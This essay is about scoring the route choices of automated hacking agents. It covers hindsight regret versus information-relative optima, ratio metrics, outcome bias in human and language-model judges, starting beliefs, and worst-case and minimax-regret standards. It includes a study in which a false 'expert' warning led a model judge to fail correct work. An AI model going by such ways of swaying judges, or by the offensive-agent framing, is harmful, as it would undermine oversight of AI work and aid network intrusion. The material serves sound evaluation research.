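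Someone who knew the right exploit would have a total of only 1 + 3 = 4 by the halfway route. An evaluator who used that figure would record a loss of 1 against every agent that made the correct choice. Eyerich and colleagues describe a planning method with the same weakness, known as "averaging over clairvoyance". It simulates many possible road conditions, finds the shortest open route for each, and averages their lengths to choose the next move. Even with unlimited simulations, it often produces a policy that isn't the best.

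### Why ratios can reverse the ranking

Subtracting the hindsight optimum from each agent's cost doesn't change how agents rank by average cost, provided they face the same mix of networks. The subtraction lowers every agent's average by the same amount, 3.1 in the two-route example. Dividing instead of subtracting in each run and then averaging, as success weighted by path length does, can change the ranking. The table applies both methods to the hidden-setting version.

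| Policy | Cost if favourable (0.3) | Cost if unfavourable (0.7) | Average cost | Average hindsight regret | Average of hindsight cost ÷ actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan first | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| A first, then B if needed | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Straight to B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.775 |

Scanning first takes the least effort on average and has the lowest average regret, but trying A first has a higher average ratio. This is because the same waste lowers the ratio more when the best route takes little effort. On a favourable network, the scan wastes 0.5 and lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.67. On an unfavourable one, a useless attempt on A wastes twice as much but lowers the ratio only to 0.8.

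More runs would not correct the ranking, since the averages would converge to 0.86 and 0.82. Replacing the hindsight optimum with the information-relative one doesn't help either. If the evaluator divides 3.6 by the cost of each run and averages the results, trying A first gets 1.58, scanning first 1.28 and going straight to B 0.90. This score gives low-cost runs so much weight that trying A first leads by more than before.

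The remedy is to average before dividing. The average hindsight optimum divided by the average cost is 3.1/3.6 = 0.86 for scanning first, 3.1/3.8 = 0.82 for trying A first and 3.1/4 = 0.775 for going straight to B. This ranks the three options correctly. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) uses the inverse ratio, so lower is better. It divides the algorithm's expected cost by the expected cost for someone who knows how long the ski season will last.

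There is still a serious argument for averaging the ratios. *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio* (Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues, 2022) argues that a decision-maker may care about doing reasonably well every time, and not only on average. In one of its examples, one box always contains 1, and another is usually empty but occasionally contains a large prize. If the prize is 102 and has a 1% chance, the second box is worth slightly more on average, 1.02 against 1. But the safe box has a much higher averaged ratio, 0.99 against 0.01, and many people would prefer it.

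But Ezra and colleagues also give an example in which the averaged ratio favours a choice that does very badly on average. For instance, one box might always contain 1, while a second contains 100 with probability 0.1 and 0.01 otherwise. The first box scores 0.90 and the second 0.11, although the second is worth ten times as much on average.

In the two-route example, wanting to avoid bad runs is not a reason to use the averaged ratio, because it ranks the policy whose cost varies most, from 1 to 5, above one that never costs more than 4.5. An evaluator concerned about high-cost runs could use a fixed budget instead, as Hoffmann prefers. With a budget of 4.5, an agent that scans first always reaches the target, while one that tries route A first runs out of budget on 70% of networks.

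## Why scoring by outcome can mark down a sound decision

In the pure-chance version of the two-route example, trying A is the better decision even when A fails and the agent ends up paying more than one that went straight to B. The argument behind this example has three premises:

1. A score of route choice should measure the quality of the agent's decisions.
2. The quality of a decision depends on what the agent knew, or could have found out, when it made the decision.
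3. The outcome of a run also depends on hidden facts and on chance.

A score based on outcomes, meaning whether the agent reached the target and the resources it used, can therefore rank a sound decision below an unsound one. This conclusion is only that such misrankings are possible, so one example is enough to prove it. How much they matter depends on how often they happen, and critics can object to each premise.

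### Choosing well and being dangerous

Someone who wants to know how dangerous an agent is may not care how well it chooses. A company that has lost control of its network is harmed just as much if the attacker chose badly and got lucky.

An agent that chooses poorly can still be the more dangerous attacker if it acts faster. In the search through ten look-alike servers, the best searcher needs 6.5 actions on average. The forgetful agent, which picks a server at random each time, needs 11, so nearly half of its actions are wasted. But if the forgetful agent takes 10 minutes per action and the best searcher takes 20, the forgetful agent gets in after 110 minutes on average and the best searcher after 130.

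The right scores for estimating danger are therefore the agent's success rate and the average effort it needs to get in. Hindsight regret measures how much effort the agent would have saved by knowing everything in advance. Decision loss measures how well it chose with the information it had, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to work on the agent's planning or its speed.

Decision quality also matters for forecasting danger, because luck on the test network may not carry over to the next one. But an evaluator who reports a success rate only as a success rate isn't grading decisions. The argument against scoring by outcome applies only when the evaluator presents the outcome as a measure of route choice.

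### Jackson's three drugs

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the right action is the one that is best given the facts or best given the evidence. The standard example comes from *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991). Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the condition without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

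Suppose B is the cure. Then B is the best choice given the facts, but Jackson concludes that Jill should prescribe A. Jill even knows that A is not the best choice given the facts, because one of the other two drugs is certain to be better.

If B and C are equally likely to be the one that kills, a reckless doctor who guesses between them will pick the cure half the time. When that happens, the doctor scores higher on outcome than Jill, whose patient still has some of the rash.

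Scanning first in the hidden-setting version is the same kind of choice as Jill's. The agent should scan even though it knows beforehand that it will end up 0.5 over the best route, whichever network it faces.

Jackson's example doesn't persuade everyone. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, distinguishes objectivists, who judge rightness by the facts, from prospectivists, who judge it by what a person could reasonably expect. She is a prospectivist, but she accepts that Jackson's case is not an argument on its own. Fred Feldman, for instance, describes a case with the same structure and insists that the right choice is the one that would actually turn out best.

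Mason also points out that people use "right" in different ways for different purposes. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may say that B would have been the right choice, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient may say that she was right to prescribe A, because he wants doctors who act rationally.

An evaluator can use both senses in the same way. Finding out that route A would have worked helps to correct the map of the network, but it is no reason to mark down an agent that had no way of knowing. The evaluator's question is also easier than the philosophers' question of what makes an action morally right, because scoring a route requires only a view of what choosing well means once someone has fixed the goal and the penalties. An objectivist can accept that Jill chose well in this sense and still say that B was the right drug.

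### When the agent should have known

Judging a decision by the information the agent had seems to excuse carelessness. An agent that never scans knows very little, so almost anything it does may look reasonable by that standard.

Guerrero (2007) describes it as commonly accepted that people are to blame for acting out of ignorance of ordinary facts only if they are to blame for the ignorance itself. In the two-route example, whether the agent is to blame for its ignorance depends on the cost of the scan. Knowing the hidden setting saves 0.7 on average, so the agent is at fault if it skips a scan that costs 0.5, but it is right to skip one that costs 0.9.

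To apply this rule, the evaluator has to start from the belief the agent should have had before its first action and treat the scan as one of the available choices. The decision loss from skipping the 0.5 scan and trying A is then 0.2. If the evaluator starts after the agent has skipped the scan, the choice is between A and B, A is correct, and the loss is zero.

The decision loss is the same however the run ends, but hindsight regret depends on luck. A careless agent's hindsight regret is 0 on a favourable network and 1, or five times the decision loss, on an unfavourable one.

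The evaluator also has to decide whose beliefs count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguish standards relative to the facts, to the person's beliefs and to the evidence. Jackson's case rules out only the first, since Jill's beliefs match her evidence. The difference between beliefs and evidence matters for agents that misjudge what they have seen:

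| What the agent does (hidden setting, scan costs 0.5) | Decision loss on its own belief | Decision loss on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gives A a 0.3 chance, skips the scan, tries A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gives A a 0.9 chance for no good reason, skips the scan, tries A | 0 | 0.2 |
| Scans, misreads "unfavourable" as "favourable", tries A | 0 | 1 |

The agent in the second row expects to spend 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 without the scan and 1.8 with it, so given its beliefs it is right to skip the scan. The agent in the third row wastes 1 on an attempt that the scan has already ruled out. A belief-relative standard gives both agents a perfect score because of their false beliefs about the network. Mason likewise objects to basing rightness on actual beliefs, as she thinks Jackson does, because those beliefs could be crazy. She prefers to ask what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances.

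Even "the evidence" can mean either all the evidence within an agent's reach or only the evidence it has used. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, a leading prospectivist, now takes the second view. Bykvist (2018), in *Some critical comments on Zimmerman's ignorance and moral obligation*, objects that this has "very troubling substantive implications". Zimmerman's view would do little harm in scoring routes as long as the evaluator applied it from the first action. Before looking at anything, an agent already knows that the setting is hidden, that a scan would reveal it and what running the scan would take, which is enough to show that it should scan.

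An agent may also have all the evidence but be unable to work out what follows from it. Mason discusses a case by the philosopher Holly Smith in which a doctor, Harry, has three treatments to choose from. Any of them might cure the patient, but the worst possible result is losing the use of a foot with one, the left hand with another and the right hand with the third. Harry doesn't know the probabilities, and a colleague who does tells him only that the treatment that endangers the foot isn't the best choice on the evidence. Harry may still sensibly pick it, because its worst result is the mildest.

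Mason replies that the colleague has more information than Harry, so the best choice on the colleague's evidence may not be the best on Harry's. Similarly, two agents on the same network can have different information-relative optima. But the reply doesn't cover an agent that has the probabilities and can't do the calculation. Mason considers full rationality too high a standard for people, and the information-relative optimum assumes full rationality. On a large network, an agent might lose 0.2 on a choice that no existing system could have got right.

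Decision loss is better read as a distance than as blame. It measures how much better a perfect reasoner would have done with the same information. A developer can use that figure without deciding whether the agent itself could have done better.

### How many runs it takes

Scoring by outcome can be defended even though single outcomes mislead, because averaging over many runs removes chance. This defense holds in the long run for the pure-chance version. An agent that tries A first will average close to 3.8 and one that goes straight to B will average 4, so the outcome score will eventually rank them correctly, though this can take a large number of runs.

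In one run, trying A first costs 5 with probability 0.7, so the agent that decided correctly does worse 70% of the time. Over ten runs, let k be the number in which A works. The total cost is then

k × 1 + (10 − k) × 5 = 50 − 4k

Going straight to B costs 40 over ten runs. Trying A first is therefore more expensive if 50 − 4k is above 40, which happens when A works no more than twice. The probability of exactly k successes is

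C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten runs succeed.

| Runs in which A works | Total cost of trying A first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.0282 |
| 1 | 46 | 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ = 0.1211 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ = 0.2335 |
| 2 or fewer | above 40 | 0.3828 |

So after ten runs, the same number of attempts that AISI reported for several models on The Last Ones, the average cost still puts the wrong agent ahead with probability of about 38%. The figure falls slowly as the evaluator adds runs:

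| Number of runs | Probability that trying A first has the higher average cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 30 | 28% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 200 | 5% |

(With 100 or 200 runs the two averages can also tie, with probabilities of about 5% and 2%.)

The decline is slow because the difference between the policies is small compared with the luck in each run. The outcome of trying A first has a standard deviation of 4 × √(0.3 × 0.7) = 1.83. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 1.83/√10 = 0.58, nearly three times the 0.2 difference that the evaluator wants to detect. Halving this noise takes four times as many runs. The median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run on the Zero Energy range is $429, and at that price 200 runs would cost about $86,000.

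Larger mistakes show up in far fewer runs. If A worked half the time, trying it first would average 3, one unit less than B. Trying A first would still give a higher figure than B in half of single runs, but the probability that its average over ten runs would be higher is only 56/1,024, or about 5%. In an example like this, ten runs are enough to expose a serious error, but not to rank two agents that both choose fairly well.

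Averaging over runs removes only the effects that vary from one to the next, so it can't remove the effect of a hidden setting that stays the same in every run.

An evaluator who splits a run into decision losses and luck can reach a verdict after one run, but only a correct probability for A makes that verdict reliable. Trying A first is the better choice only if A works more than a quarter of the time. If the true probability were 0.2 instead of 0.3, trying A first would average 4.2, and the evaluator would praise the wrong agent however many runs there were. The agents' average results don't depend on anyone's estimate of that probability, so it makes sense to check a decision-based score against them when there are enough runs.

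### How people judge decisions when they know the result

Many evaluators ask an expert to read the log and rate the agent's choices instead of computing a score. The expert usually knows how the run ended. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for cases where knowing the result changes a person's rating of a decision, even though the result is irrelevant to the decision's quality.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, ran five experiments to test whether a decision's outcome affects how people rate it. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision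 0.85 on average if they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 if they read that the patient had died.

Across seven such pairs of cases, decisions with good results scored 0.70 points higher on average. The students rated the successful case higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed one higher in 9%. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the measured effect is probably smaller than the real one.

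The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but their ratings still differed by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

In a medical case, the students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description mentioned. Baron and Hershey therefore asked 40 people to rate decisions about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. The decision scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

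The bias also affected ratings of decisions to play safe. Taking the certain $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. An evaluator judging an agent that took B is in a similar position after seeing in the configuration file that A would have worked.

In another experiment, students in a class on decision-making imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each $20. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it, and a black card is a reason to switch. The classmate switched either way, so the classmate who had lost was the better decision-maker. But 13 of the 29 students who read about the winner became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and only one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about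 the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. FORRT's replication database entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists no other replication of the 1988 study.

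Unlike participants in the original study, most of the replication's online participants thought that outcomes should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people said that outcomes shouldn't count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). An evaluator therefore can't assume that reviewers agree that a decision's quality depends on the information available at the time, let alone that they rate decisions that way.

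None of these participants were security experts reading logs, so the effect may be larger or smaller for such experts. It is unlikely to reverse, given that it appeared even with a roulette wheel.

Judging by outcome is sometimes reasonable, however. Baron and Hershey explain that a result can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew, if the judge doesn't already know that. Suppose an evaluator has no log and learns only that an agent tried A in the hidden-setting version, and whether A worked. Of 200 agents, 100 always scan first and 100 always try A without scanning. The scan leads 30 of the first group to try A, and all of them succeed. In the second group, 30 succeed and 70 fail. An agent that succeeded therefore has an even chance of having scanned, while an agent that failed certainly didn't scan, so the evaluator can reasonably think less of the agent that failed.

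An evaluator who has the log can see whether the agent scanned, so the result adds nothing on that point. But the agent may have picked route A because of something it learned in training about that kind of server. If it never wrote that reason down, its success is weak evidence that it had one.

### Language models as judges

Evaluators increasingly use language models to read the logs, as in the study described earlier, where five models diagnosed why hacking agents struggled. To test directly for outcome bias, evaluators could give a model judge two copies of a log that differ only in whether the last exploit happened to work, then compare its ratings of the decision to try that exploit. No such test has turned up so far for models that judge agent runs, so the evidence is indirect.

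The closest study is *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), which tested how models learn from results. Some AI agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next. Nakayashiki built 256 artificial tasks, each with two tools that differed only in reliability. In the log, the better tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter decided whether the run succeeded or failed. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log and picked a tool for the next run.

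The tools' track records were long enough that one more result could not make the worse tool the better choice. But when the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models tested picked the worse one in 11.6% of the next runs if they had read a lesson written about that failure. They picked it in 0.4% of runs if they had read an irrelevant note instead, even though they still knew about the failure, so the increase came from the lesson. When the instructions for writing the lesson also told the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand, the rate was still 7.5%.

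Chance clearly influenced the next choice in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, while any effect in the other five, all Claude or GPT models, was below 10 percentage points. Nakayashiki also found that the effect was about 18 points without a statement in the log about whether failures were independent, and only 4 with a statement that they were. Part of the larger figure may be reasonable caution, since a recent failure could mean that the tool has developed a fault. An attacker has the same problem when deciding whether an exploit failed because of a hidden setting or by chance.

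Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect. If judges behave like lesson-writers, they will be more likely to mark down an unlucky agent than to reward a lucky one. But choosing a tool is a different task from rating someone else's choice. An earlier study that Nakayashiki cites, by Almeida and colleagues (2024), is closer to judging. It repeated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. The effects were much larger in language models than in people, though those models are now at least two years old.

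*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests model judges for known biases, including "fallacy oversight", where a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. A judge with this bias would miss a repeated inspection in a run that found the credential.

Letting a judge check the facts for itself may not stop other information from biasing its score. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two model judges that inspected the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also seen a false warning, supposedly from an expert, gave the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores influence a judge's own score. It tried remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning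 nor an explicit warning reduced the influence.

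## Which starting belief the standard should assume

In the hidden-setting version of the two-route example, the setting favours A in 30% of the networks the agent might face. The information-relative optimum of 3.6 depends on that figure. If the probability that the setting favours A is p instead, going straight to B still gives 4, scanning first averages 1.5p + 4.5(1 − p), and trying A first averages p + 5(1 − p).

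| Probability p that the setting favours A | Straight to B | Scan first | A first | Information-relative optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The optimal policy is undefined until someone fixes p. Going straight to B is best if p is below 1/6, scanning first is best if p is between 1/6 and 1/2, and trying A first is best if p is above 1/2. An evaluator who could pick p freely could therefore give any of the three policies a perfect score.

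Hoffmann thinks the starting belief should ideally capture what different kinds of real hackers know before an attack. He suggests the results of common scanning scripts could supply it, but he considers the question "still wide open".

The main candidates for the starting belief are the distribution that generates the test networks, an expert's expectations, the agent's own beliefs, and no distribution at all, which means judging by the worst case. Using the generating distribution rewards agents that know how the test networks are made, while using an expert's expectations rewards agents that know what real networks are like. An agent judged by its own beliefs only has to act consistently with them, and worst-case scoring favours caution.

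### The trouble with a single range

Suppose the hidden setting on a hand-built range blocks A. Going straight to B then costs 4, scanning first costs 4.5, and trying A first costs 5. Going straight to B therefore ranks first on this range, even though it has the worst average cost of the three policies. More runs would not change the order, because nothing varies between them.

On a range with the favourable setting, trying A first scores 1, scanning first 1.5 and going straight to B 4, where lower is better. Scanning first has the lowest average score but comes second on both ranges, so testing on a single range cannot show that it is the best policy.

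An evaluator can fix this by building variants of the range. If three of ten variants favour A, one run on each gives averages of exactly 3.6, 3.8 and 4. The order is correct whenever between a quarter and a half of the variants favour A. But someone has to decide how many variants favour A, which amounts to choosing a starting belief.

### Drawing a new network every time

A program that generates networks at random makes this choice explicit. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) introduces one called StochNASim, an extension of the simulator NASim. Each episode takes place on a new network of five to eight hosts, divided into subnets with firewalls between them. The generator gives each host a new operating system, service and process. The agent starts on a host at the edge of the network and must gain administrator control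 of two sensitive hosts.

Each exploit works against only one combination of operating system and service. A scan deducts 1 point and an exploit deducts 3, and even the right exploit fails by chance 10% of the time. Each sensitive host is worth 100 points. The agent sees only the result of its latest action, so it needs some form of memory to use earlier results.

Simon and colleagues compared five versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, that differed in how they handled memory. The best version added a running table of everything the agent had discovered to its observations. Its training levelled off after about a million steps. The others, including two with more elaborate memory (a recurrent network and a transformer), took two to four million steps and ended with lower rewards.

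They also trained the best version on just four fixed networks, one of each size. It averaged 195 points on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. The same algorithm trained on regenerated networks averaged 167 in both training and testing. Like Schwartz's agents, the agent that averaged 195 could memorize its training networks, so the other agent probably lost much of the 28-point difference because it still had to search.

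The generator also produces regularities that an agent can learn. Four of the five versions did best on networks with seven hosts. Simon and colleagues attribute this to a rule that a user subnet holds at most five hosts, which makes the seventh host's position easy to predict. A starting belief that treats every layout as equally likely would leave out this regularity, and the optimum computed from it would be too high. An evaluator who chooses the generator's distribution has to include such regularities, even though an agent that exploits them has learned nothing about real networks.

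### What first access to a host should cost

StochNASim's parameters are simple enough to calculate an information-relative optimum for getting a first foothold on a reachable host, which is one part of the attack. The calculation assumes that the generator picks one of the two operating systems and one of the two services for each host, uniformly and independently, and that no firewall interferes. One service per host fits the paper's rule that each host runs fewer services than exist. The four possible combinations are then equally likely, and each has its own exploit.

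An attacker with the map repeats the right exploit until it works, because failures are pure chance. The average cost is 3/0.9 = 3.33. An agent without the map can first scan for the operating system and the service, which raises the average cost to 1 + 1 + 3.33 = 5.33.

To show that 5.33 is the optimum, we need to check that neither scan is a waste. Suppose the agent skips both and tries one of the four exploits. It works with probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. To be generous, suppose that a failure also reveals the host's whole configuration for free. The average cost is still

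3 + 0.775 × 3.33 = 5.58

which is more than 5.33. So the agent should scan before trying anything. After one scan, two combinations remain, and a second scan brings the remaining cost to 1 + 3.33 = 4.33. Guessing works with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so under the same generous assumption it costs 3 + 0.55 × 3.33 = 4.83. The second scan is worth making too.

The table compares this policy with less careful ones that try the remaining exploits in turn and start again if the right one failed by chance.

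| Policy | Average cost | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Right exploit at once, with the map | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Both scans, then the right exploit | 5.33 | 3.11 |
| One scan, then the two remaining exploits in turn | 6.17 | 2.72 |
| No scan, all four exploits in turn | 8.83 | 2.94 |

Scanning twice is the best-scoring policy without the map, even though it takes the most actions. This may help explain why the paper's three best versions all finished in about 15 to 20 steps but earned rewards ranging from about 140 to 180. One of them, the transformer, never scanned and tried every exploit in turn. An evaluator who counted only steps would have seen little difference between it and an agent that scanned before acting.

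The 2-point gap between 5.33 and 3.33 comes from missing information. An agent that scans twice has no information-relative regret, while one that never scans has a regret of 3.5. These figures hold for the generator's distribution. If nine out of ten hosts had the same combination, the agent should try the matching exploit first, because it would work 81% of the time. Even if it then scanned twice after a failure, it would average 3 + 0.19 × 5.33 = 4.01.

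### What an expert would expect

A hand-built range has no generator, so the evaluator might ask an expert how likely each configuration is. Sarraute and colleagues describe a case where this is natural. A company tests its own network regularly, and the testing tool has a record of each machine's configuration from the last test. Users may have changed their machines since then, so the starting belief should depend on which configurations are common and how much time has passed.

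In the two-route example, suppose the setting favoured A at the last test and each month there is a 10% chance that someone permanently changes it. After n months, p is 0.9ⁿ. The best policy is to try A first through month 6, scan first from month 7 through month 17, and go straight to B after that. Two evaluators who disagree only about the date of the last test could therefore disagree about which agent chose well.

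A more awkward problem is that test ranges, unlike typical networks, are usually designed to have a way in. StochNASim's generator also guarantees one. In the earlier single-machine example, an attacker whose first exploit had failed was right to give up, because the second had only a 5% chance. If at least one of the two had been guaranteed to work, the second would have been certain to succeed. An agent that suspects it is in a test may therefore do better than an expert on company networks would think possible.

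When nobody has relevant experience, modellers often make every possibility equally likely. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019) calls this an "unbiased prior belief". But the result depends on how the modeller lists the possibilities. With two settings, favourable and unfavourable, p is 1/2, and scanning first ties with trying A first at an average of 3. If the modeller splits the unfavourable setting into two ways A can be blocked, p drops to 1/3 for the same network, and scanning first is better, averaging 3.5 against 3.67.

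An expert can give a range for p instead of an exact figure. If the expert is confident that p lies between 0.2 and 0.4, scanning first is the best policy across the whole range. Compared with scanning first, trying A first loses between 0.1 and 0.3, and going straight to B loses between 0.1 and 0.7. The ranking of those two reverses at p = 0.25, so the evaluator can say which policy is best but should leave the order of the other two open.

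### The agent's own beliefs

Judging an agent by its own beliefs means the evaluator doesn't have to say what the agent should have expected, but it excuses false beliefs, as the previous section showed. It also creates a practical problem, because the evaluator has to find out what the agent believes.

If the evaluator infers the starting belief from the agent's actions, the standard becomes circular. An agent that goes straight to B acts as if p were below 1/6, and one that tries A first acts as if p were above 1/2, so each gets a perfect score under the belief inferred from its own actions.

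Asking the agent to write its beliefs down may not help either. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, tested this on a puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the safe door 85% of the time. Opening the indicated door after a single report loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5).

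In the tiger puzzle, one agent kept a written summary of what it believed. It opened a door on the first turn in all 40 episodes and was right in 32. An agent that kept no summary did the same. When a separate program calculated the correct probabilities and gave them to the model, the model listened 1.45 times on average and was right in 95% of episodes. The written belief had no visible effect on what the agent did in this puzzle, so it would have been a poor basis for judging the agent's choices. The model was GPT-4o, which is old by now, and a similar test on a small attack graph showed no clear difference in the points the agents earned.

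An agent's beliefs are more useful for finding out why it lost points. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) has the attacker pick the policy that would be best if its view of the defences were right, then calculates how often that policy succeeds against the actual defences. An evaluator could do the same. An agent that believes p is 0.1 should go straight to B. If p is actually 0.3, this costs 4 instead of 3.6, and the wrong belief accounts for the whole loss of 0.4. If the agent tries A first while believing p is 0.1, it is also planning badly.

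### Doing without a distribution

The remaining option is to judge each policy by its worst case, which seems to avoid the question of probabilities but still requires choosing a measure. The worst case can be measured by the cost itself, by hindsight regret, or by the ratio of the cost to the hindsight optimum, and these give three different answers in the hidden-setting version.

| Policy | Highest cost | Highest hindsight regret | Highest ratio |
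|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to B | **4** | 3 | 4 |
| Scan first | 4.5 | **0.5** | 1.5 |
| A first | 5 | 1 | **1.25** |

(Bold marks the best policy in each column.)

Most work on the Canadian traveller's problem without probabilities uses the ratio. *The Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted and arbitrarily weighted outerplanar graphs* (Beaudou, Bergé and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the distance the driver travels divided by the distance the driver would travel knowing in advance which roads are blocked. If up to k roads may be blocked, the best ratio a driver can guarantee on every map without making random choices is 2k + 1.

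The hardest case is a map with k + 1 identical routes of length 1 from the start to the destination, where k of them are blocked just before the end. The driver has to follow a route almost to the destination to find out whether it is blocked, and drive back if it is. Since the driver's plan is fixed, an opponent who knows the plan can block every route except the one the driver will try last. The driver then makes k failed round trips of length 2 and one successful trip of length 1, for a total of 2k + 1, compared with 1 for someone who knew which route was open.

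A driver can do at least this well on any map. Let L be the length of the shortest open route. After every failure, the driver can return to the start and take the shortest route not yet known to be blocked, which is never longer than L. Each failure reveals at least one new blocked road, so the driver fails at most k times, travels at most 2L each time, and then makes a final trip of at most L.

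An attacker doesn't have to travel back, so each failed route adds at most L instead of 2L, and the ratio falls to k + 1. With nine of ten routes blocked, a driver may need to travel 19 times the shortest distance, while an attacker needs at most 10 times the minimum effort.

Choosing routes at random helps against an opponent who has to place the blockages in advance. Bellitto, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs*, report that the best average a driver can guarantee against such an opponent is k + 1. On the identical routes, a driver who picks the order at random makes k/2 useless round trips on average, for an average of 2 × k/2 + 1 = k + 1. An attacker who picks the order at random averages k/2 + 1, or 5.5 with nine blocked routes.

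The best achievable worst-case ratio also depends on the layout of the map. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) presents a strategy whose worst ratio grows in proportion to √k on grids without holes where all roads have the same length. Beaudou and colleagues prove that a ratio of 9 is achievable, however many roads are blocked, if all roads have the same length and every junction lies on the outer edge of the map. So an evaluator who avoids probabilities still has to specify which networks are possible and how many routes may be blocked.

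An agent also gets no credit under worst-case ratios for knowing what is likely. Suppose exactly one of two routes is open, and 90% of the time it is the first. An attacker who starts with the first route averages 1.1 attempts and one who starts with the second averages 1.9, but both have a worst-case ratio of 2.

### Regret that no policy can remove

The strongest argument for worst-case standards is that averages can hide rare failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner, a mouse that always goes there scores almost perfectly on average. A hacking agent that always uses the same exploit could look just as good until it meets a network where that exploit fails.

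Some researchers therefore train agents on the environments that give them the highest regret, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still describes this as the field's general aim. In the maze, this would mean moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to look for it. The goal is a minimax-regret policy, which is one whose highest regret is as low as possible.

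But these programs measure regret against the best policy for each particular environment, so it includes the loss caused by missing information. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) calls this part irreducible regret, because better learning can't remove it. It is zero if one action is best in every state that the agent considers possible. With two states and two actions, each of which is better in one state, multiplying each state's probability by the loss from choosing wrongly there gives two products, and the irreducible regret is the smaller one. Without the scan, the two-route example gives 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the irreducible regret is 0.7, which matches the difference between 3.8 and 3.1.

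Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show how irreducible regret can mislead training in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal at the left end in one and at the right end in the other. The agent earns 1 point for finding the goal and loses 1 for choosing the wrong end. It can only guess, so it averages 0 and its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. In ordinary mazes the regret is at most 0.9. A program that chooses training mazes for the highest regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, where there is nothing left to learn, and the agent may never get good at ordinary ones.

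This happened in their experiments, including one where the agent had to pull the right lever out of 64, for 1 point if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent could see which lever was right in some rounds but not in others, and points in the hidden rounds were multiplied by ten. Guessing in the hidden rounds gives an average regret of about 19.7, while the worst possible choice in the visible rounds has a regret of only 2. The standard method trained the agent almost entirely on the hidden rounds, where it learned to guess, and the agent then failed even when the answer was visible.

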